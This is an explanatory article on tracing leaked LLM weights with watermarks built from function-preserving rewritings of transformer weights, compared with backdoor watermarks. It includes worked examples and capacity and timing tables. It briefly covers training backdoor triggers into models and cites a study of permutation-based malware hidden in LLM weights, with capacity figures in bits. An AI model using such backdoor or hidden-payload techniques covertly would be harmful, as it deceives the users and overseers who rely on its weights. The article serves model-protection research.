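# Watermarking transformers through functional invariants, compared with backdoor watermarks

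## What a model watermark is and who checks it

A model watermark is a hidden signal that a developer puts in a neural network to recognize copies of it later. A copy of a large language model is a file of weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Anyone who has the file can run the model, modify it and pass it on.

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, describe a provider, Alice, who distributes her model to many users, each called Bob. Before distributing the copies, Alice puts a different identifier in each one, a short message that names the recipient. If a copy turns up in public, she reads its identifier to find out whose it was. By then, somebody has probably fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data), quantized it (stored its weights with fewer bits) or pruned it (set its smallest weights to zero).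 Film studios already use this practice, called traitor tracing, to trace a leaked film to the person who received that copy, as Fernandez (2025) describes in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*.

Such leaks have happened. In early 2023 Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, and CyberScoop reported that a download link soon appeared on the message board 4chan. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu". According to VentureBeat, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral then wrote that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized, watermarked version of an old Mistral model. He did not say in the statement how the watermark worked or whether it had helped Mistral identify the customer.

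Tracing a leak is a narrower task than proving ownership. Alice can usually tell that the leaked model is hers by comparing its weights with her own, so she only needs to identify the recipient. In an ownership dispute, two parties claim the same model and an outsider has to decide between them, so the proof must hold up against a dishonest claimant. Lineage tests, which don't require an inserted mark, establish whether one model's weights derive from another's. *SEAL* (2025) proposes a watermark and rates earlier methods separately on lineage and ownership.

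Watermarks in the text that a model writes nudge its choice of words so that a detector can later recognize a passage as machine-written, but they do little to protect the model itself. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, point out that someone who runs the model on their own device can find and strip such a watermark by local analysis. Similarly, Fernandez notes that users of the open-source image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its watermark by disabling one line of code.

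Papers use the terms "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. A survey, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), classifies model watermarks under "fingerprinting", while *SEAL* distinguishes the two. Checking whether something was inserted into the model is safer than relying on the label.

### Kinds of check

A white-box check needs the suspect model's weights. A black-box check needs only the model's answers to queries, typically through a company's programming interface. A non-blind check also needs the original, unmarked weights.

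Alice's check is white-box and non-blind, so it requires the suspect model's weights and the original model. She has both, because the leak is a weights file and she kept the original. Fernandez and colleagues add that few organizations can train such models, and that altered copies tend to resurface in public or become obtainable through legal process. *VertMark* (2026) considers instead a suspect model that sits behind an interface, where nobody outside can inspect it, and concludes that white-box marks are hard to use in practice. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) raises the same objection. The disagreement is about which thief to expect. White-box checks suit a leaker who posts the weights file, but if a firm quietly sells access to a stolen model, the developer needs a black-box check, at least until a court orders the firm to hand over the weights.

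Who runs the check also matters. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, call a scheme privately verifiable if the checker must see the secret key. The owner can convince a third party only if that party is honest and keeps the key secret. In a publicly verifiable scheme, the owner proves the mark is present through an exchange of messages without revealing the key. Private verification is enough for Alice's internal inquiry, but it is much less suitable once she accuses a customer. A non-blind check makes this worse because an outside examiner would also need her original weights.

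### What a good mark has to do

Most papers judge watermarks by some version of four criteria. One is utility, which means that the marked model works as well as the unmarked one. Adi and colleagues define utility as roughly equal accuracy. Fernandez and colleagues also measure distortion, the share of next-token predictions that differ between the two models. Distortion is the stricter measure, since two models can be equally accurate and still give different answers.

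Robustness means that the developer can still read the mark after ordinary changes to the model. Security means that the mark holds up against deliberate attack. It should be hard to notice, remove or forge, and it should withstand collusion, in which several recipients combine their copies to hide who leaked the model. Papers often blur the two, although a mark can do very well on one and badly on the other.

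Adi and colleagues define security against an attacker who lacks the secret marking key. A watermark is unremovable if this attacker, given the marked model and the marking algorithm, cannot in reasonable time produce an equally accurate model that fails the check. It is unforgeable if the attacker cannot convince a third party that they own the model. A further condition, non-trivial ownership, rules out keys prepared in advance that would "verify" on models their holder has never seen. *VertMark* lists a related requirement, reliability, under which unmarked models should not test positive.

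Capacity is the number of bits the mark can carry. Ten bits are enough to tell 1,024 recipients apart, but a usable scheme needs many more, partly to tolerate damage and partly so that an unrelated model will not match some recipient by chance. A mark with no message can still show that a model is the developer's, but not who leaked it.

### The parts of a transformer

Where a watermark can go in a model depends on how the model's weights are arranged. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The description below closely follows the notation of Fernandez and colleagues.

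The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix E has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the row for each input token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 32 layers, and its d is 4,096.

Attention lets information move between tokens. Let z be the matrix with one row per token. An attention head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get queries, keys and values:

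Q = zW_Q, K = zW_K, V = zW_V.

The head's output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V, where d_k is the number of columns in Q and K. The product QKᵀ holds a score for each pair of tokens. Softmax turns each token's scores into weights that sum to one, and the token's output is the sum of the rows of V, weighted accordingly. Several heads run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by an output matrix, W_O, to get back to d numbers per token.

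The feed-forward block processes each token separately. In its basic form, it computes ReLU(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b_1 and b_2 are learned offsets. Each column of W_1 and the matching row of W_2 form one hidden neuron. LLaMA uses a variant called SwiGLU in place of ReLU.

Residual connections add each block's output to its input, so every layer takes its input and gives its output in the same d coordinates. Reordering those coordinates in one place therefore requires reordering them everywhere. Before each block, normalization rescales a token's vector to a standard size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. After the last layer, one more normalization and a matrix W_out produce a score for every possible next token.

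Attention alone ignores word order. Many models, including LLaMA, add this information with rotary position encoding, which pairs up the coordinates of each query and key and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between the query at position m and the key at position n is then z_m W_Q R (z_n W_K)ᵀ, where R is a rotation matrix that depends only on n − m. Because R sits between W_Q and W_K, it limits how much anyone can change those two matrices without changing the scores.

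### Three meanings of "invariant"

Both of the weight-marking papers introduced above have "invariant" in their titles, and they mean different things by it.

For Fernandez and colleagues an invariant is an operation. It turns weights θ into different weights θ′ such that the model's output f_θ′(x) equals f_θ(x) for every input x. A plainer name is a function-preserving rewriting. Suppose someone swaps two hidden neurons in a feed-forward block, exchanging two columns of W_1, the matching entries of b_1 and the matching rows of W_2. The block adds up the same contributions in another order, so the file has changed and the function has not. (On real hardware, rounding can cause tiny differences.)

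Guo and colleagues use "invariant" to mean a quantity computed from the weights that stays the same when the weights are rewritten without changing the model's function. They use the product of queries and keys. In a toy head with a single query weight of 6 and a single key weight of 2, doubling the first and halving the second gives 12 and 1, and the product is still 12. In a full-sized head, replacing W_Q with W_Q P and W_K with W_K(Pᵀ)⁻¹, for an invertible matrix P, leaves W_Q W_Kᵀ unchanged. With rotary encoding, P must also be compatible with the rotations.

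A quantity is invariant only under a particular family of rewritings. W_Q W_Kᵀ is unchanged by the rewriting just described, but reordering the d shared coordinates of the whole model also reorders the product's rows and columns.

Authors often use the third meaning without saying so, and may call a feature of the weights invariant because fine-tuning leaves it nearly the same. Algebra doesn't guarantee this, because fine-tuning is meant to change what the model does. In the toy example, nothing forces the 12 to stay near 12 once training resumes. Guo and colleagues rely on a mathematical identity, which no experiment could overturn, for stability against rewritings of the query and key matrices. For fine-tuning, pruning and quantization, they rely on measurements of three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. These measurements may well be sound, but a longer training run or a different architecture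 could give different results.

### From trained marks to marks without training

The first watermarks for neural networks were embedded during training. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) marked image classifiers this way. They averaged the filters of one layer into a single list of weights w and drew a secret random matrix X as the key. Bit j of the message is 1 if the sum of X_ji w_i over all i is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. They added a penalty for wrong bits to the usual training objective, so the network learned the message along with its task. A 256-bit mark did not raise the error rate on a standard set of small images, which was 7.97 percent with the mark and 8.04 percent without. All 256 bits survived the pruning of 65 percent of the marked layer's weights.

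The first paper on model watermarking averaged the filters in a layer because their order is arbitrary. Changes to the weights that preserve the network's function were therefore already a problem for watermarking. Averaging solved only part of it, because reordering the previous layer's filters would still scramble the averaged weights, w.

Uchida and colleagues also tried to write the mark into a finished network while changing the weights as little as possible. A weak setting left about a third of the bits wrong. A stronger one got every bit right but raised the network's error rate from 8.04 to 10.57 percent, so they concluded that the mark had to be added during training. They also suggested fine-tuning a separate mark into each recipient's copy in case one leaked.

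Adi and colleagues also worried about customers reselling a model, but they objected that the owner could use a key like X only once, since anyone who learns it can remove the mark. They instead used backdoors, which had until then mainly been seen as a security threat. The owner trains the network to give chosen wrong answers on a secret set of inputs, called triggers, and later checks a suspect model by querying it with them. To guard against false claims, the owner commits to the triggers in advance using a cryptographic scheme that keeps them secret until the owner reveals them and prevents the owner from changing them.

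Both approaches require training, and Alice must repeat it for every Bob. For a thousand recipients, she would need a thousand fine-tuning runs, each producing a slightly different model whose quality someone should test. Fernandez and colleagues observed in 2023 that earlier work had stopped at networks of about 300 million parameters, roughly a hundredth the size of the LLaMA models they were considering. Function-preserving rewritings require no training. They also avoid the damage that Uchida and colleagues found when they edited a finished network, because the changes to the weights cancel out. Applying one type of rewriting throughout a 70-billion-parameter model took between 17 and 106 seconds on ordinary processors.

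A developer can therefore put a watermark in three places. An equivalent-copy watermark gives every recipient the same function with the weights arranged differently, and the arrangement encodes the identifier. Its weakness is that a recipient can rearrange the weights again. An invariant-quantity watermark alters the weights to put the mark in a quantity that such rearrangement doesn't change, but this slightly changes the model's function. A backdoor watermark is a behavior that the developer has to train into the model. All equivalent copies share that behavior, so rearranging the weights doesn't affect it, but anyone who finds the triggers can see it.

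## Changes to a transformer's weights that leave its outputs the same

Equivalent-copy watermarks depend on a supply of different sets of weights that give a model the same outputs. Most known ways to produce them insert an invertible matrix M and its inverse into the weights. Where a model multiplies by a matrix A and later by a matrix B, its developer can replace A with AM and B with M⁻¹B. If nothing happens between the two multiplications, M and M⁻¹ cancel. Usually the model applies another operation in between, such as ReLU, a normalization or a position rotation, and then M must give the same result whether it is applied before or after that operation. ReLU treats each coordinate separately, so a matrix that reorders the coordinates meets this condition, but a general rotation does not.

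Fernandez and colleagues catalogued many of these rewritings in 2023. *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes* (Luan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended the reorderings to newer attention designs. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026), a study of hidden malware, proved that the reorderings leave the outputs the same and calculated how much information they can hold. All the proofs assume exact arithmetic.

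### Reordering feed-forward neurons

A permutation matrix Π has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a matrix by Π on the right reorders its columns, and multiplying it by Πᵀ on the left reorders its rows in the same way. The transpose of Π is its inverse, so ΠΠᵀ is the identity matrix.

To reorder the hidden neurons of the feed-forward block, ReLU(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2, set

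W_1′ = W_1Π, b_1′ = b_1Π, W_2′ = ΠᵀW_2.

The values that reach ReLU are now (xW_1 + b_1)Π, the old values in a new order. ReLU handles each one separately, so its output is ReLU(xW_1 + b_1)Π. Multiplying by ΠᵀW_2 cancels the Π. The offset b_2 stays where it is, because the block adds it after summing over the neurons. (The formula in Luan and colleagues reorders b_2 and leaves b_1 alone, which must be a misprint.)

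For example, a small block could have two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs, with x = (1, 2) as the input and b_2 = (0, 1).

| Neuron | Column of W_1 | Entry of b_1 | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Row of W_2 | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | (1, −1) | (3, −3) |
| B | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | 0 | (4, 2) | (0, 0) |
| C | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 2 | (2, 3) | (4, 6) |

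The contributions add up to (7, 3), and b_2 brings the output to (7, 4).

Now store the neurons in the order C, A, B. With semicolons between rows, the matrices change from

W_1 = [1, 1, −1; 1, −2, 2] and W_2 = [1, −1; 4, 2; 2, 3]

to

W_1′ = [−1, 1, 1; 2, 1, −2] and W_2′ = [2, 3; 1, −1; 4, 2],

and b_1 changes from (0, 1, −1) to (−1, 0, 1). On the same input, the values before ReLU are 2, 3 and −2, and ReLU turns them into 2, 3 and 0. The output is 2·(2, 3) + 3·(1, −1) + 0·(4, 2) + (0, 1) = (7, 4), as before. Both matrices have to change together. With W_1′ and b_1′ but the old W_2, the output would be (14, 5).

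LLaMA's SwiGLU block has two input matrices and computes (σ(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up)W_down, where σ is a smooth function and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Wood and Stringer show that the same argument holds if the columns of W_gate and W_up and the rows of W_down are all reordered in the same way. Each layer can use a different order.

For any positive c, ReLU(cu) = c·ReLU(u), so a developer can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and offset by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the output. Guo and colleagues include one such factor for each feed-forward layer. In a SwiGLU block, this scaling fails for W_gate because σ(cu) does not generally equal c·σ(u). It still works for W_up, whose output doesn't pass through an activation function, so a developer can multiply a column of W_up by c and divide the matching row of W_down by c.

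### Reordering attention heads

The output matrix W_O contains one block of rows for each attention head. Concatenating the heads' outputs and multiplying by W_O gives the same result as multiplying each head's output by its own block and adding the results. Because the order of addition does not matter, the developer can reorder the heads without changing the layer's output by moving their column blocks in W_Q, W_K and W_V and their row blocks in W_O to match. A layer with 32 heads has 32! possible orders, about 2.6 × 10³⁵.

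Many newer models use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting several query heads share one key head and one value head. This rules out most orders, because a query head has to stay with its own key and value. Let h_k be the number of key heads and g the number of query heads that share each one. Whole groups can trade places, and the query heads within each group can take any order, so the number of allowed orders is

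h_k! · (g!)^h_k.

Two groups of three heads allow 2 · 6² = 72 orders, compared with 720 for six independent heads. Luan and colleagues give the example 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, which swaps the two groups and shuffles the heads within each. Llama 3.1 8B has eight groups of four, which allow about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ orders per layer, or 52 bits, compared with nearly 118 bits for 32 independent heads.

### Reordering the coordinates that all layers share

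Each layer's neurons and heads can be reordered independently of other layers. The residual stream is the running vector to which every block adds its output, and reordering its d coordinates requires using the same permutation matrix S throughout the model.

The developer first replaces the embedding matrix E with E′ = ES, so each token's vector z enters the first layer as zS. The next step depends on the model's normalization. LLaMA uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average of its squared coordinates) before applying the gains. Reordering the coordinates doesn't change the root mean square, so if the developer also replaces the gains g with gS, the result is the old normalized vector in the new order.

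The matrices that read the residual stream are W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_1, or W_gate and W_up in a SwiGLU block. Reordering their rows turns W_Q into SᵀW_Q, and likewise for the others. The S on the incoming vector cancels with Sᵀ, so every query, key, value and hidden neuron is unchanged. This doesn't affect rotary position encoding, which acts on the coordinates inside a head.

The matrices that write to the stream, W_O and W_2 (or W_down), have their columns reordered, along with any offset that follows them. A block that used to produce y now produces yS. The residual connection adds this to its input:

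zS + yS = (z + y)S.

A layer that receives reordered vectors therefore outputs reordered vectors, and this holds for every layer in turn. After the last layer, the final gains take the same order and W_out becomes SᵀW_out, which cancels S.

Fernandez and colleagues described this rewriting without a full proof and left the gains of the final normalization out of their list of affected parameters. Wood and Stringer added those gains and proved the result for any number of layers. They also observed that the rewriting reorders every weight matrix in the model, which no local reordering does.

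Some models tie their embeddings, meaning that W_out is the transpose of E. Reordering preserves this relationship because it changes E to ES and W_out to SᵀEᵀ, which is the transpose of ES. Luan and colleagues note that a developer then applies the permutation to the shared matrix only once.

### Scaling a normalization gain

LLaMA-style models normalize the stream just before each block, and nothing but matrix multiplication follows the gain. The developer can pick a vector α with no zeros in it, multiply the gains by α coordinate by coordinate, and divide the rows of the next matrices by the same numbers:

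g′ = α ⊙ g, W′ = diag(1/α)W.

Here diag(1/α) is the matrix with the numbers 1/α_i on its diagonal. If α doubles the third gain, it also halves the third row of W, and the product is unchanged. Every matrix that multiplies the normalized vector must be rescaled this way. For the normalization before attention, these matrices are W_Q, W_K and W_V, and for the one before a SwiGLU block, they are W_gate and W_up. LayerNorm, an older normalization, also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset, which must be multiplied by α too. Each normalization in the model can have its own α.

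This freedom depends on the architecture. In the original transformer design, normalization comes after the residual sum, so the normalized vector feeds both the next block and the residual path. An α that scales coordinates by different amounts would distort the sum that the next normalization receives. Scaling every coordinate by a single number still works if the block's output matrix is multiplied by the same number, because the next normalization divides it out. The scaling formulas in Guo and colleagues use one number per normalization and fit this older design.

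The scaling of the final normalization does not work in models with tied embeddings, because dividing the rows of W_out by α would also divide the columns of E and so change the vectors that enter the first layer.

Luan and colleagues report that scaling does not preserve the outputs of Google's Gemma-7B, which they attribute to a "non-linear scaling" in its normalization. Gemma's public code multiplies by a gain of 1 + w, where w is the stored parameter, so multiplying w by α doesn't multiply the gain by α. Storing α(1 + w) − 1 in place of w would, which suggests that Gemma's weights can still be scaled without changing its outputs, but with a different formula.

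### Invertible matrices inside an attention head

With an invertible matrix P on the queries and its inverse transpose on the keys, the attention scores become

zW_QP · P⁻¹W_Kᵀzᵀ = zW_QW_Kᵀzᵀ,

which is what they were. In a head with 128 coordinates, P has 128² = 16,384 entries to choose. Reordering the coordinates inside a head is the special case where P is a permutation matrix.

Rotary encoding rules out nearly all choices of P. The rewritten score contains PRP⁻¹ where the original had the position rotation R. The two agree only if PR = RP for every distance between tokens.

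R is a chain of 2×2 rotations R_1, R_2 and so on along the diagonal, each turning its own pair of coordinates at its own speed. Cut P into 2×2 blocks P_ij in the same way. The condition PR = RP then becomes

P_ijR_j = R_iP_ij.

When i and j differ, P_ij must be zero, because no nonzero matrix can convert a rotation at one speed into a rotation at another. When i equals j, P_ii has to commute with a rotation of the plane. Other rotations commute with it, since turning by 30 degrees and then 50 is the same as turning by 50 and then 30. Scaling both coordinates equally also commutes with it, but stretching only one does not. Each P_ii is therefore a rotation by some angle φ_i multiplied by a number λ_i. Fernandez and colleagues stated that matrices of this form work, and Luan and colleagues proved that no others do.

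For such a P, the inverse transpose turns the keys by the same angles and divides them by the same factors. The head with 128 coordinates has 64 pairs, each with an angle and a factor, so 128 free numbers remain out of 16,384. Reordering coordinates inside the head is no longer possible either, because the rotation speeds would need the same reordering. These speeds are usually fixed settings, shared by all heads, that can't be changed through the weights file.

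Other attention designs also change which matrices a developer can insert. Under grouped-query attention, all the query heads in a group must use the same P because they share one set of keys. Some models normalize each query and key before comparing them, which Fernandez notes also affects the choice of matrices. Because this normalization discards length, the developer can enlarge the queries without shrinking the keys. But a P that stretches some directions more than others no longer cancels out, and learned gains on the queries and keys can rule out rotations as well.

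No such obstacle lies between the values and the output matrix. A head mixes the values of different tokens using its attention weights A, then multiplies by its block of W_O. Replacing W_V with W_VC and the block with C⁻¹W_O gives

AzW_VC · C⁻¹W_O = AzW_VW_O

for any invertible C. Softmax affects only A, which the change does not touch, and standard rotary encoding rotates queries and keys but leaves values alone. Guo and colleagues include this rewriting, which is missing from the 2023 list. They write it for a single head. With several heads, each needs a C of its own, because each has different attention weights and a matrix that mixed values across heads would not cancel.

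In a rotary model, the weights can be changed much more freely between values and outputs than between queries and keys. A layer with 32 heads of 128 coordinates has 524,288 free parameters between values and outputs, and 4,096 between queries and keys. Grouped-query attention with eight value heads reduces the value-output figure to 131,072, because heads that share values must also share C.

A developer can apply several rewritings to the same copy, since each one leaves the function alone. For one head of a model that normalizes before each block, reordering the shared coordinates, scaling the gain and inserting P and C gives

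W_Q′ = Sᵀdiag(1/α)W_QP, W_K′ = Sᵀdiag(1/α)W_K(Pᵀ)⁻¹,

W_V′ = Sᵀdiag(1/α)W_VC, W_O′ = C⁻¹W_OS,

with gains g′ = (α ⊙ g)S. Fernandez and colleagues say that such steps can come in any order. That is true of the function, but the weights can differ. Scaling by α and then reordering produces a different file from reordering first and then scaling by the same α, so whoever undoes the steps has to know the sequence.

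### Rotating the residual stream

Permutation matrices are a special case of orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. In a model with RMSNorm, the developer can apply any orthogonal matrix U to the residual stream, much as S reorders it. *QuaRot* (2024), a paper on running language models at 4-bit precision, uses this result and credits it to Ashkboos and colleagues.

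Apart from the gain, RMSNorm only divides a vector by a multiple of its length. Since xU is as long as x,

RMSNorm(xU) = RMSNorm(x)U.

Models add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. *GLF-Q* (2026), which applies the same rotation to image models, shows that the identity still holds with this constant included. The rest of the proof follows the one for S. Matrices that read the stream become UᵀW, matrices that write to it become WU, and the residual sum keeps the common factor U. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) gives the proof for a whole block, combining U with separate orthogonal matrices inside the attention heads.

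The gain multiplies each coordinate by a different number, and a rotation mixes coordinates, so the two do not commute. Before rotating, the developer can multiply the gains into the rows of the next matrices and set the gains to one. After the rotation, another scaling can make the gains uneven again. In a model with tied embeddings, moving the final gain into W_out makes W_out differ from the transpose of E, so the developer has to store the two matrices separately unless that gain is the same for every coordinate.

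Rotation is harder with LayerNorm because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, which a general rotation moves. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that the preceding layers can absorb the mean subtraction, since it is multiplication by a fixed matrix, leaving an RMSNorm with a gain and an offset. The outputs stay the same, but the new file needs a program that runs RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm, so the change is not only to the weights.

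For d = 4,096, choosing U means choosing about 8.4 million numbers, although the whole model must use the same U. According to *ARO* (2026), most research on such symmetries has focused on the query-key product, and relatively little on the residual stream. For example, the 2023 catalogue of watermarking rewritings includes reordering the residual stream but not rotating it.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

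Some models replace the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. A router scores each expert, selects those with the highest scores and mixes their outputs according to those scores.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer can also reorder the experts. Wood and Stringer apply the same permutation to the experts and to the router's matching rows and offsets. Each expert gets a new number but keeps its router score, so the router selects the same experts and mixes their outputs in the same proportions. Within each expert, the developer can reorder the hidden neurons independently of the other experts.

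Their test case was GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, which also has offsets in the attention layers and the router. Reordering the shared coordinates doesn't move some of these offsets, because the query, key and value offsets are arranged by head and the router's offset by expert. Reordering the heads and experts does move them. Wood and Stringer prove that all these reorderings are compatible, because each acts on a different axis of the weight arrays.

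### How much information an order can hold

A list of n distinct items has n! orders, so choosing one can record log₂(n!) bits, rounded down. For example, three neurons have six orders and can record two bits. For large n, this number is close to n·log₂(n/e), where e is about 2.718, so it grows slightly faster than the length of the list. The items must be distinct because swapping two identical rows changes nothing, but identical rows are very unlikely in a trained model.

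Mistral 7B has n = 4,096 shared coordinates, so this comes to about 43,250 bits. Each of the model's 32 layers also has 14,336 hidden neurons, whose order can record about 177,000 bits per layer. The total is about 5.7 million bits, or 714 kilobytes, with more than 99 percent from the neurons. Wood and Stringer made the same calculation for other models.

| Model | Shared coordinates | Separate lists of neurons | Neurons per list | Total bits |
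|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 2,048 | 22 | 5,632 | 1,384,746 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 14,336 | 5,715,794 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 28,672 | 30,750,685 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 768 | 2,880 | 22,261,012 |

GPT-OSS 20B's total is close to that of a model more than three times its size because each of its 24 layers has 32 experts, and each expert is a separate list. These totals leave out the order of the attention heads, which would add only about 1,660 bits over all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

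An identifier needs only a tiny part of these totals, so capacity does not limit an equivalent-copy watermark. Alice can use the surplus for redundancy or to choose orders that differ widely between recipients.

Scalings, rotations and invertible matrices cannot be counted in this way, because their entries vary continuously. The number of bits they can hold depends on the smallest difference Alice can still measure after someone has modified the copy. Luan and colleagues built their watermark from permutations alone partly for this reason. Even a small numerical change to the weights can shift a scaling factor, but it leaves the order of the rows intact unless it is large enough to make one row look like another.

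## Giving each user a different but equivalent copy

An equivalent-copy watermark needs no training and hardly changes the model's behavior. Fernandez and colleagues found that rounding altered fewer than 2 percent of LLaMA's next-token predictions. Marking a 70-billion-parameter model by reordering its heads and neurons took 37 seconds on two processor cores, so the same cores could mark a thousand copies in about ten hours.

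The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* classifies this approach as "structural weight watermarking". In the survey's general definition of a weight watermark, the decoder takes only the marked model. Alice's check, however, is non-blind, because reading the message in the new order requires knowing the old one. A recipient with a single copy has no other version to compare it with.

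### Encoding the identifier

Alice first lists the places she can rewrite independently of one another, such as the order of the neurons in one layer. Luan and colleagues call each such place a slot, a term that applies to both schemes described here. A layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 11,008 hidden neurons. Fernandez and colleagues pick 2^k of their possible orders at random, number them, and use only those. With k = 4 there are sixteen orders, so Alice's choice of one records four bits.

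In the paper's example, the model has 32 layers with two slots each, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block. Alice splits a recipient's 256-bit identifier into 64 four-bit chunks, one per slot. If a slot's chunk is 0110, the binary form of 6, she applies order number 6 there. An identifier of this length allows about 10⁷⁷ different copies.

To read the identifier from a leaked copy, Alice goes through the slots one at a time. She applies each of the sixteen orders to the original matrix, subtracts the result from the leaked matrix, and adds up the squares of the differences. The order with the smallest sum gives her that slot's four bits. Cutting the identifier into chunks makes this search feasible, because she makes 64 × 16 = 1,024 comparisons instead of 2²⁵⁶.

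The three neurons in the worked example above, A, B and C, have the columns (1, 1), (1, −2) and (−1, 2) in W_1. Suppose Alice uses four of the six possible orders, so that k = 2, and finds a leaked copy whose columns are (−0.9, 2.2), (1.1, 0.8) and (0.8, −1.9). Fine-tuning or quantization has changed every number slightly.

| Chunk | Order of neurons | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | A, C, B | 10.95 |
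| 01 | B, A, C | 39.75 |
| 10 | C, A, B | 0.15 |
| 11 | C, B, A | 16.35 |

The chunk is 10, because its order gives the smallest sum by a wide margin. A wrong order matches each column with an unrelated one, so its sum includes the full difference between neurons, while the right order leaves only the changes made after Alice marked the copy. The contrast is much clearer in a real matrix, which has tens of millions of entries.

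Alice then compares the 64 extracted chunks with every identifier she has issued and counts the chunks that differ. She accepts the closest identifier if its count is below a threshold she set beforehand. If she drew the identifiers at random, two of them have a one in sixteen chance of matching on each four-bit chunk, so they match on about four of the 64 chunks on average. Alice can therefore identify the right recipient even if many of the extracted chunks are wrong.

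In their experiments, Fernandez and colleagues raised k to 8, so each slot had 256 candidates and each choice encoded one byte. They tested three types of rewriting. Permutations reordered attention heads and neurons, encoding two bytes per layer. Scalings multiplied the gains of both normalizations in each layer by random factors between 0.1 and 10, also encoding two bytes per layer. Rotations turned each pair of query and key coordinates by a random angle, encoding one byte per layer. A model with 32 layers can hold 64, 64 and 32 bytes respectively, or 160 bytes with all three combined. When rewritings affect the same matrices, Alice reads them in the order she applied them and undoes each one as she goes.

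### What a copy costs

Fernandez and colleagues timed all three types on LLaMA models of four sizes, averaging across 100 runs on two processor cores with 480 gigabytes of memory and no GPU. The times are in seconds.

| Model size | Insert permutations | Insert scalings | Insert query-key rotations | Read permutations | Read scalings | Read query-key rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 31.7 | 6.0 |
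| 13 billion | 7.0 | 4.9 | 15.8 | 14.1 | 30.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 billion | 19.3 | 8.7 | 47.3 | 31.7 | 54.7 | 13.5 |
| 70 billion | 37.1 | 17.5 | 106.0 | 56.3 | 110.0 | 21.5 |

Insertion time grows roughly with the size of the model, since Alice has to rewrite the matrices in full. Reading time grows more slowly, by a factor of between three and six from the smallest model to the largest, almost certainly because Fernandez and colleagues compared only 100 rows of each matrix in the main experiments. They say this makes reading about a hundred times faster. Reading with full matrices took around 20 minutes, so the reading times in the table, which are in seconds, must come from the 100-row comparison.

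The shortcut is less accurate on heavily modified copies. After crude 3-bit quantization, Alice read 72.0 percent of the permutation bytes correctly from 100 rows and all of them from the full matrices. After strong random noise, the figures were 51.4 and 99.6 percent. The other two types had fewer errors. Quantization caused errors in about 2 percent of the scaling bytes and none of the query-key rotation bytes. Neither pruning half the weights nor fine-tuning caused errors for any type, even with the shortcut.

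A small sample makes the right candidate harder to identify because its lead over a wrong one grows in proportion to the number of entries Alice compares, while the random scatter in that lead grows only with the square root of the number. If she compares a hundredth of the entries, the lead shrinks tenfold relative to the scatter. Alice reads a mark only when a copy has leaked, so she can easily spend the full 20 minutes. Sampling is more useful for a first look, or for a developer who wants to scan many public models.

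The papers don't mention the burden of distributing the copies. A 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and each recipient must download a different file. Alice doesn't have to keep all those files, only the original weights, the numbered candidates (or the random seed that generates them) and a list of who received which identifier.

### An order that was never on the list

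The closest-match procedure always returns an answer, even when every candidate fits badly. If somebody has shuffled a layer's neurons again, the leaked order almost certainly matches none of Alice's candidates. Alice could notice that even the smallest difference is suspiciously large, but the 2023 method doesn't include a test for this.

Luan and colleagues also object that two issued identifiers may be equally close to the extracted one, and that the threshold for accepting a match has to be set from experience. Long random identifiers make ties very unlikely, so the first objection mainly applies to a developer who hands out consecutive numbers. The second is harder to dismiss if Alice means to accuse a customer. The scheme Luan and colleagues propose uses only permutations and changes the procedure in three ways. Alice chooses orders that make a tampered slot recognizable, encodes the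 identifier so that the intact slots make up for the tampered ones, and reads the order directly, without a list of candidates.

The scheme uses every available slot. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has 33 slots. Each of its 16 layers has one for its attention heads and one for its neurons, and the order of the coordinates that all layers share provides one more. Rotary encoding rules out slots inside the heads.

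In each slot, Alice uses only derangements, which are permutations that leave no item in its original place. Luan and colleagues worry that holders of several copies could compare them, find items that never move, and so recover part of the original order. A random permutation leaves one item in place on average, however long the list is, so the rule makes little difference for 8,192 neurons and more for a handful of attention heads. It reduces capacity only slightly in both cases, because about 37 percent (1/e) of permutations are derangements.

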